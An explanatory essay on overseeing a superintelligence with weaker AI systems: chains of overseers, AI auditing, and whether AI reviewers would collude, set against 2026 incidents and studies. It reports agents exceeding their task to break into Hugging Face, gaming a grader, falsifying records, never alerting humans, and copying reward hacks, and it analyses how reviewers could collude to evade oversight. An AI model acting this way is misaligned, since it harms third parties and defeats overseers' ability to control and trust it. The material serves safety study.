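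Stages can also affect one another in ways that weaken the chain. B might approve a version of C that is honest but understands computer security poorly, which would make C a worse overseer of S than its general rating suggests. An overseer might also collude with the system it oversees, in which case the size of the gap between them hardly matters.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The proposal depends on the overseer having an advantage, such as the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, finding the two large primes whose product is a given number may be impossible in practice, but anyone who is given the primes can confirm the answer with one multiplication. An overseer in that position can be much less clever than the system it checks.

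Machine-checked proofs are the strongest example of a weaker system checking a stronger one. The author writes the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on why the proof works or who wrote it. A superintelligence could write a proof that no human could follow, and an ordinary computer could still reject it if one step were wrong. As long as the checker has no faults, a false proof is no more likely to pass when its author is more intelligent.

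This already works for some software. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its review of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic proof that they ran correctly. The firm's AI agents modeled the system in Lean, and the work produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of Miden's core library. The firm's tools also found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' money.

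A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the Lean model matches the real software and that "correct" means what its users want. S could prove that a program controlling a laboratory robot never sets a temperature above a certain limit, but it could not prove in the same way that a medicine is safe, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of a patient.

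Much of what people would want from a superintelligence is hard to check, like the medicine. If S recommends a research programme, an overseer can check the quotations and the arithmetic but might need years of trials to learn whether the central idea was right. Every step of a plan can be sensible and the plan can still leave S in control of a second data centre. Advice is even harder to check, because S could mislead people while saying only true things, by leaving out the best option.

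*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that if safety research is handed over to AI agents, they could make systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they are not deceptive. The research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success and are hard to supervise, and human approval does not establish that the work is correct. If the agents all overestimate the safety of a certain kind of training, for instance, their reports will agree with one another and the next generation will inherit the mistake.

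A deceptive system makes checking even harder because it can choose where to put its errors. An overseer that catches 99 percent of ordinary mistakes might catch far fewer of the ones S chooses to get past it, much as KataGo misjudged the positions its adversary steered it into.

Debate is meant to restore the overseer's advantage on such questions. A judge who could not find the weak point in S's research plan might recognise it if a rival system pointed it out. Debate seems to be the best hope for tasks without proofs, although the rival has to find the weak point and be willing to reveal it.

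S's makers could also restrict S to work they can check reliably, such as software with proofs. They would then have much less reason to worry about deception, but they would give up most of the medical research they built S to do. A competitor that accepted unchecked advice might overtake them.

### AI auditing AI in 2026

The largest public test of using AI to investigate other AI came after OpenAI's agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the three could not have read them all themselves. They relied on agents running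 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000.

The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

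The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, since the other agents had approved of the act. The investigators saw no clear lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

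The case is discouraging for oversight in stages. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis of the records, said that the analysing agents were about as capable as the agents they studied. They struggled even so, and S would be well ahead of its overseers. But Albergotti (2026) goes too far in concluding, in the Semafor article *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, that countering rogue AI with other AI fell short in a real-world test. The investigators did reconstruct most of what happened, and explaining a complicated event afterwards is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

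In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how reliable AI auditors were on records that human reviewers had already labelled. They gave several models, including GPT-5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, records of agents working on METR's test tasks. Some agents had cheated on the task (reward hacking), and others had deliberately hidden their abilities (sandbagging).

When the auditors were set so that they wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless records, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. The sandbagging results are less certain, since most of those agents were following instructions to sabotage their work, and a system with its own motive might be harder to catch. Stricter auditors caught more misbehaviour but raised more false alarms.

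Misbehaviour may be rare, in which case false alarms could outnumber real detections even at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Suppose the weaker systems audit 10,000 records and 100 of them contain sandbagging. The table shows what one auditor would find at the rates above, and what two would find if their mistakes were independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases caught | False alarms |
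|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 80 | 495 |
| Two auditors, either can raise it | 96 | 965 |
| Two auditors, both must agree | 64 | 25 |

With one auditor, people have to examine about six false alarms for every real case. A second auditor can reduce missed cases or false alarms, but not both. If both auditors came from the same developer, the second would help less than the table shows.

Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not yet seem practical where people must catch nearly every case. A company that wants to know whether its agents cheat more than last month's can tolerate some misses. Overseers of S may not be able to tolerate any, because a single missed record could be the one in which S gets a copy of itself out of the company.

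Some auditors may also refuse the job. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label any of the records, although Hall and Thompson suspected that different instructions would have worked. METR's investigators had a similar difficulty until OpenAI turned off some safeguards for them. A coalition should find out before an emergency which of its members will do this work.

Auditing also changes how a system behaves. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled an agent that can break a rule and then try to hide the evidence. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that more frequent audits deter some violations in the model but lead the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. Nobody has yet measured this in real agents. METR's investigators did find that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records studied, all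 on a small scale and easy to spot. S's makers could reduce the risk by having a separate company keep the records where S cannot change them.

UK AISI has also found that new models often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. This is a particular problem for oversight in stages, because A, B and C each become overseers by doing well in tests.

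## Keeping AI systems from colluding

A chain of overseers fails if one of them sides with the system it is checking, and a coalition fails in the same way if its members keep one another's secrets. Drexler thinks people can prevent this without making any single system trustworthy, by setting the systems against one another under conditions that make a shared deception hard to keep up.

### From Minsky to the 2025 restatement

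The idea is older than most work on AI safety. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler discussed it around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish. Minsky was a founder of AI research and had chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. In 1970 he had told *Life* magazine that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back.

Section 20 of Drexler's 2019 report is about "oracles", Bostrom's word for AI systems that answer questions and do not act on the world. A common objection to using one superintelligent oracle to check another was that the two would collude. Drexler replied that nobody had made an explicit case for this. He quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the argument rested on many unstated assumptions.

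In 2022 Drexler posted a revised version online, which added communication between the systems as a separate condition and started a long exchange with Yudkowsky. The 2025 restatement fits the idea into what Drexler calls an "agency architecture". Some AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in steps, while further systems monitor compliance with budgets and rules and report to people. Large human organisations already divide their work this way. In the running example, S could still design the research, but it would not choose the plan, pay for it or judge the results.

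### Six conditions

Suppose S proposes a two-year programme of drug trials, and one part of it would quietly give S a second data centre. S's makers send the plan to all twenty weaker systems for review. The review fails through collusion if some of the twenty notice the problem and keep silent.

AI systems might collude without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, such as secret meetings between companies, from tacit collusion, in which each company watches what the others do and matches it. The conditions Drexler now lists apply to both.

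| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | The plot survives a few of them | One is enough to ruin it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two can exchange messages | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
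| Repetition | The same systems meet again and see one another's choices | Each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows all of this | Each lacks important parts of it |

Having many reviewers helps only if any one of them can stop the plan. If S's makers go by majority vote, S needs only eleven of the twenty to collude and can ignore nine honest ones. A critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both points hold, because a coup needs only enough supporters, while a deception needs the silence of everyone who knows about it. S's makers should therefore let any reviewer halt the plan by pointing out the flaw. This rule would also halt some harmless plans. If each reviewer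 wrongly objects to 1 percent of them, and the reviewers' errors are independent, at least one of the twenty will object to about 18 percent.

S's makers could make the reviewers less similar by using systems with different training and giving some of them the sole job of finding faults in other systems' work. Drexler argues that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment", meaning that AI systems with very different designs would have as much trouble sharing goals with one another as people have giving goals to AI.

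Limiting communication among the reviewers is easy in principle, since each can send its opinion only to a person. But all twenty have to read the plan, which S wrote, and S could include an offer in it that a capable reviewer would recognise and a person would miss. A short, standard format for plans would leave less room for this.

Repetition matters because it gives colluders a way to punish one another. Suppose two reviewers each gain 10 points in every round in which both keep silent. A reviewer that reports the other gains 15 points once, but the other never cooperates again, and each then gets 5 points a round. If δ is the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now, silence pays when

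10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A reviewer that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one should keep silent, and one that expects no next round should report. Drexler would therefore run each review on a fresh copy of a fixed model with no memory of earlier reviews.

Shared knowledge is the hardest to remove. A reviewer that does not know who else has the plan, or whether the plan is real, cannot be sure that it is safe to stay silent. But language models learn from much of what people have written, probably including Drexler's proposal. Drexler replies to such objections that an arrangement does not have to meet every condition, so if one safeguard fails, the others remain.

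These conditions suit systems that review a plan much better than systems that have to fight. To hunt for copies of S across many networks, the twenty would need to exchange messages, remember what they had tried and know what the others were doing, all of which makes collusion easier. S's makers could use separate systems for reviewing and fighting, but the systems that fight would lack most of Drexler's protection against collusion.

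### Collusion among pricing agents

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several of these conditions in a simulated market. Language models acted as rival sellers and set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Nobody told them to cooperate, but two similar sellers that valued future profits usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

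| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two alike | 195 | 22% |
| Three alike | 208 | 36% |
| Four alike | 542 | 11% |
| Five alike | Never | 3% |
| Two, one seeking only immediate profit | 141 | 10% |
| Two, one unable to see the other's past prices | 151 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 458 | 21% |
| A language model and a simple trial-and-error program | Never | 2% to 8% |

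Most of these results support Drexler. Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals or unequal information, and it did not last with five sellers or with two very different kinds of program. The exception is that prices rose higher with three sellers than with two.

When the models differed in size, collusion was slower but still happened, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow. This is a problem for a coalition, because S's reviewers are weaker than S, and that alone would not make them different from it in the way Drexler requires.

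A seller that fixes prices has much less to hide than a reviewer that conceals a plot, and the sellers in these experiments could not report each other. The experiments are better evidence about which conditions affect collusion than about how likely AI systems are to conspire.

### What each extra reviewer adds

Suppose each of n reviewers would report a plot with probability p, independently of the others. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

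1 − (1 − p)^n

Under this formula, even very unreliable reviewers are likely to produce a report if there are enough of them. If each has only a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 64 percent with twenty reviewers and more than 99 percent with a hundred. This arithmetic underlies Drexler's claim that untrustworthy members can form a trustworthy group.

Independence does nearly all the work. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all the reviewers share a disposition to stay silent, perhaps because their training had the same fault. Otherwise they behave as before. The chance of a report is now

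0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

which can never exceed 70 percent, however many reviewers S's makers add.

An intermediate case is closer to the running example, in which three developers trained the twenty systems. Suppose each developer's systems have a 30 percent chance of sharing the disposition, independently of the other developers' systems. The chance that all three groups have it is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so the ceiling rises to about 97 percent. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the reviewers are split as evenly as possible among the developers and that each reviewer without the disposition has a 5 percent chance of reporting.

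| Reviewers | All independent | Three separate groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 49% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 70% |

With twenty reviewers, drawing them from three developers instead of one adds very little, because the main problem is that each reviewer rarely reports. Variety matters more as the group grows. If S's makers already have a hundred reviewers from one developer, nine hundred more of the same kind would add less than half a percentage point, while replacing two thirds of the hundred with systems from two other developers would add 22 points.

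The formula gives the same answer whether the reviewers choose to stay silent or all miss the same flaw, but the remedies differ. Better training in computer security might correct a shared blind spot, but it would make colluding reviewers better at hiding what they were doing.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but S would try to lower it. If S plans a plot that would give the reviewers something they want, each of them has a reason to keep quiet. Yudkowsky's objection starts from this problem.

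### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the opposing case in *AGI Ruin*. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If they would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is arrogant for people, who are much less intelligent, to expect to stop them.

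Yudkowsky also explains how AI systems might collude without trusting each other. A sufficiently intelligent system could predict what another would do by studying its code or modeling its reasoning. Each could then adopt a rule to cooperate with any system that it predicts will cooperate in return. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can confirm that the commitment is real, it approves the design.

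People cannot join a bargain like this because they cannot confirm what a superintelligence will do. Yudkowsky argued during the online exchange that if they could confirm this, they could bargain with a single AI and would not need an elaborate arrangement of rival ones.

This is a serious problem for Drexler's conditions. Cutting the channels between reviewers prevents them from negotiating, but Yudkowsky's systems do not need to negotiate if each can work out what the others would agree to. Even a reviewer with no memory and only one decision to make could work this out. Drexler considered a version of this problem in 2019 and answered that systems clever enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that different systems exist, including judges and competitors, and would conclude that a joint deception was too risky.

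### Two systems that could share control

A simple game shows how much collusion depends on what the systems want. Two reviewers, A and B, both see that S's plan could be altered to put them both in control. A wants as many paperclips as possible, and B wants staples. Complete control is worth 1 to each, and no control is worth 0. If both keep silent, they take control and divide it equally. If either reports, people stay in charge, give each system that reported a reward worth r, and switch off any that kept silent.

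| | B keeps silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps silent | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets r |
| A reports | A gets r, B gets 0 | A gets r, B gets r |

A and B can both gain from cooperating even though they want different things, because their game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total is the same in every outcome. Here the total is 1 if both keep silent, but if r is 0.1, it is only 0.1 or 0.2 if anyone reports. A puts no value on staples, but half a universe of paperclips is still far better for A than none.

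The game would be zero-sum if A hated staples as much as it liked paperclips. B's complete control would then be worth −1 to A, and an equal division would be worth 0, no better than leaving people in charge. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he doubted that anyone could set goals so precisely with present training methods. Another participant in the online exchange argued that the game is zero-sum anyway, because in the end only one AI can own everything. That might be true once people had lost all power, but while people can still switch both systems off, A and B share a strong interest in stopping them from doing so.

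A common interest does not guarantee that AI systems will cooperate. If system A expects system B to report, A does better by reporting too. Let q be the probability A assigns to B keeping silent. Silence is worth 0.5q to A and reporting is worth r, so A should keep silent only if q is greater than 2r. If r is 0.1, A should keep silent when it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B will too.

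The bargain looks worse to each member as the group grows. Twenty systems that divide control equally get 0.05 each, which is less than a reward of 0.1, so each should report the collusion regardless of what the others do. If the reward is only 0.01, silence is worthwhile for a system that sees more than a 20 percent chance that all nineteen others will keep silent, which means being about 92 percent sure of each one if their choices are independent. This supports Drexler's view that larger groups make collusion fragile, provided that the reviewers cannot verify one another's intentions. If they can, as Yudkowsky expects, each can be nearly certain of the rest, and adding members matters much less.

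The result also depends on how large r can be. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would value a twentieth of the universe far more than anything people could offer, so r would be almost zero, but a system that wants only good marks for its reviews could get everything it wants by reporting. Competition authorities similarly reward reporting by letting the first cartel member to confess escape the fine. However, a system would have to believe it would receive the promised reward, and it might not if it expected people to switch it off after learning what it could do.

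A might also fear that B would turn on it after they had won. If A thought it had only a one in ten chance of getting its half, silence would be worth at most 0.05, less than a reward of 0.1. Some of Drexler's defenders argue that alliances between misaligned systems would therefore be temporary, and that people could ally with some systems against the others, as countries with little in common have done in wartime. Yudkowsky again answers that people would be the only party unable to check whether their allies meant to keep their word.

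### Unified minds and long-range goals

The example of paperclips and staples assumes that each AI system is a single mind with a lasting goal that covers the whole future, and that it would wait years to achieve that goal. Drexler rejects these assumptions in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one died out, whereas developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks. A very capable system could design a machine or criticise a plan and then stop, with no further goal that a bribe could advance.

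Drexler also argues that anyone who rules out the whole approach has the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that all sufficiently capable systems would collude under every arrangement, while he has to show only that some arrangements prevent it. Yudkowsky conceded in their exchange that sets of superintelligences that betray one another could exist, but doubted that current training methods would find them.

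Drexler is right that a single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute the claim that AI systems always collude. But S's makers have to know that their own arrangement prevents it. His account of what developers select for has become less reassuring as companies train agents to pursue goals over long tasks. He acknowledges that such training, and the human behaviour that models imitate, can produce systems with goals of their own.

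In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano thinks that reasoning about one another's code will not matter much for early cooperation between AI systems, because the systems will be too messy. They would have to study one another's behaviour with much the same tools as people use. He also thinks the checks need not depend on the systems' goals, because developers can keep training and searching for critics until they find one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals.

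This improves the prospects for the twenty weaker systems, which are not superintelligent and could not read S's intentions from its code. But developers can reward a critic only for objections they can judge. A critic might learn which objections people can confirm, raise all of those, and still keep silent about a flaw it expects nobody to find.

On a middle view, Drexler's arrangement could work with a large and carefully designed group, but Yudkowsky is right about pairs, and two unconstrained superintelligences would almost certainly collude. That would count against debate, which relies on just two systems. Collusion would matter less if the AI systems only suggested where to look and an ordinary program with a guaranteed method did the checking, as with machine-checked proofs.

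The payoffs fit the middle view fairly well. Two systems need little confidence in each other to split everything in half, but in a group of twenty, each needs much more confidence and gets only a twentieth. These figures hold only if the systems have separate interests, and twenty copies of one model may not.

### Whether today's models are different enough

In 2019 Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services. Instead, a few companies train very general models and run each as many copies. The copies have the same training and knowledge, and the companies try to give them the same values. Different instructions can make two copies behave very differently, for example when one writes a plan and the other criticises it. Nobody knows whether they would still behave differently if they had an opportunity to collude.

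Drexler accepts that copies are a problem. He suggests that for some purposes people should treat any number of them as a single source of information. Counted this way, S's makers have three reviewers rather than twenty. People could also rerun a copy from a saved state under slightly different circumstances to see whether its answer changes.

Even three may be an overestimate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so the reviewers that S's makers would most like to use may be the least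 independent.

The same researchers simulated a labour market in which twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 percent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but the gap is very large. Twenty models reviewing a plan could similarly all miss the same flaw.

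*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three companies, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar basic designs. The training data may also have included some of the outcomes.

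If the errors of n forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. Adding more would hardly help, because that number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

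These figures may exaggerate the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect. Some questions are hard for everyone, so models could share many mistakes without sharing a fault. The result also depends on which models a researcher compares. An honest mistake is also different from a decision to hide a plot. Two models could give the same wrong answers in chemistry but differ about whether to report S, or give different answers and both keep silent.

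Companies are unlikely to supply the missing variety by accident. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared scoring method can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less precise methods would. Each bank in the coalition has good reason to buy the best fraud-detection model. If they all buy the same one, S has only one model to fool or win over.

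S's makers could deliberately vary the reviewers by including older models, systems with a different basic design and people with no stake in the project. Some of these reviewers would be worse at the job. In the earlier calculation, a hundred reviewers from one developer had a 70 percent chance of producing a report. A hundred from three developers would have a 78 percent chance, even if each were only half as likely to report. With twenty reviewers, the mixed group would have the lower chance, at 29 percent against 45. A large group therefore gains from variety even when it halves each reviewer's chance of reporting, but a group as small as the one around S should first find reviewers that are more likely to speak up.

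## How AI agents behave in groups

Drexler calculates that large groups of reviewers have an advantage because only one of them has to speak up. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had something serious to report, as hundreds of them were breaking into Hugging Face's systems, but METR's investigation found none that told a person.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work from 7 July on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

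On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages on an internal system that many agents shared, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. METR found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

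The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But the published description of the test had led them to believe that a grader would check how they had obtained each code. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it and they could have passed by submitting the codes.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR later concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the grader and only 21 in helping other agents.

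The agents gained their first real foothold on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

The agents were fairly well organised. The one that started the board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more computing time left. This second agent sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. The agents assigned owners to shared files and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their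 messages cryptographically.

These arrangements often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none of them answered. Another complained that the other agents were ignoring its requests to pause.

### Objections that never reached a person

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote that its own task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it", and decided to continue.

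A few agents did refuse. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. OpenAI found several that withdrew, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also restrained one another. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed, although both were working from computers that agents had broken into.

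METR searched its records for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 0.25 percent chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert would have been 95 percent. The reviewers in the earlier calculation each had a 5 percent chance, twenty times as high. Either these agents were far less willing to report than those reviewers, or their choices were not independent. Both are likely, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model.

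This is evidence against expecting large numbers of agents to produce a whistleblower unprompted. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's arrangement, which gives reviewers the job of finding faults and a person to report them to, whereas OpenAI had given these agents neither. METR also relied on AI to search the records, so it may have missed an attempt.

### Who stopped it

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its monitoring, which uses language models to separate real alarms from daily noise, flagged the break-in. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. It then used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. Most of those actions had failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but failure did little to set the agents back, and they kept trying until something worked.

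The defenders also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face therefore shut out an attack that had already lost its main coordinators, and nobody can say how the company would have done against the full group.

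OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognize the coordination. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents taking the same test and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared system until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge of the response did not realize that agents had been coordinating. Within days, the agents had a new board.

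By the time OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm again on 19 July, agents had gained control of one of the company's research clusters. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had used material that the earlier agents left behind. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests.

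When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not discover until 20 July that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

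The agents found one another within hours. Their opponents could phone one another openly, but did not realize they had the same problem until a week after the attack ended.

### A civilisation or a security failure

People have argued about how to describe the incident. The writer Rao says the descriptions range from an early outbreak of "autonomous machine civilization" to an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software and excessive privileges.

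The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds a view close to the first. He counts each community the agents built up on the board as a separate civilisation. The second civilisation attacked Hugging Face and the third attacked OpenAI. He finds the third more worrying and points out that METR's investigation did not cover it.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* by Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report to Patel's description of agents as "giddy with excitement". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argues that treating the agents as people distracts from serious technical blunders and even wins OpenAI admiration.

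*Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) described a swarm of agents as little more than a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into pieces and hands them out. Most commercial swarms work this way. Newport, a sceptic, partly retreated from this description in a September correction, because METR's details implied many hundreds of separate runs that nobody had set up as a team.

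Better isolation would have prevented these events, as sceptics say, because the agents would never have met. But it does not explain why nine in ten of them joined the attack once they had met, even though many recognised it as out of bounds. Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and believes this training led to the unauthorised messages. The setting also mattered. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to attack computers outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

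OpenAI calls the incident both an "outlier scenario" and a "warning shot". Both descriptions fit, because impossible tasks, very long runs and a shared place to write may rarely occur together in a test, but a company that runs thousands of agents for months will eventually encounter all three at once.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models to test directly what happens when agents never see one another's messages, which an incident cannot show. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

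Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to return the wrong answer that the test expected.

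Vaid found that 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether it had been accepted. Nobody told the agents to copy one another, but 94 percent of those that saw cheating code that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

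Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives its results in several of them.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No earlier work | 6% |
| No earlier work, but a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
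| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, unmarked | 64% |
| The same, with a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted, with such a warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the rejected cheat still copied it. Vaid describes this as little protection, which is a bit harsh, because 96 percent copied accepted cheats, though that figure comes from a different experiment. Still, 34 percent is more than five times the rate of cheating among agents that had seen no cheat. In another experiment, where the marking was automatic, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

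Vaid offers two explanations. The mark may act as permission, and the agents' written reasoning often mentioned it. The cheat may also show the agent a method that works, which would explain why so many agents copied a rejected cheat.

Seeing a cheat that was accepted and having a teammate both seem to play a part in whether agents cheat, but the teammate may matter less than Vaid's comparison with human conformity suggests. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when the record presented the same cheat as a teammate's work.

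The habit of cheating carried over within a conversation but hardly at all to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

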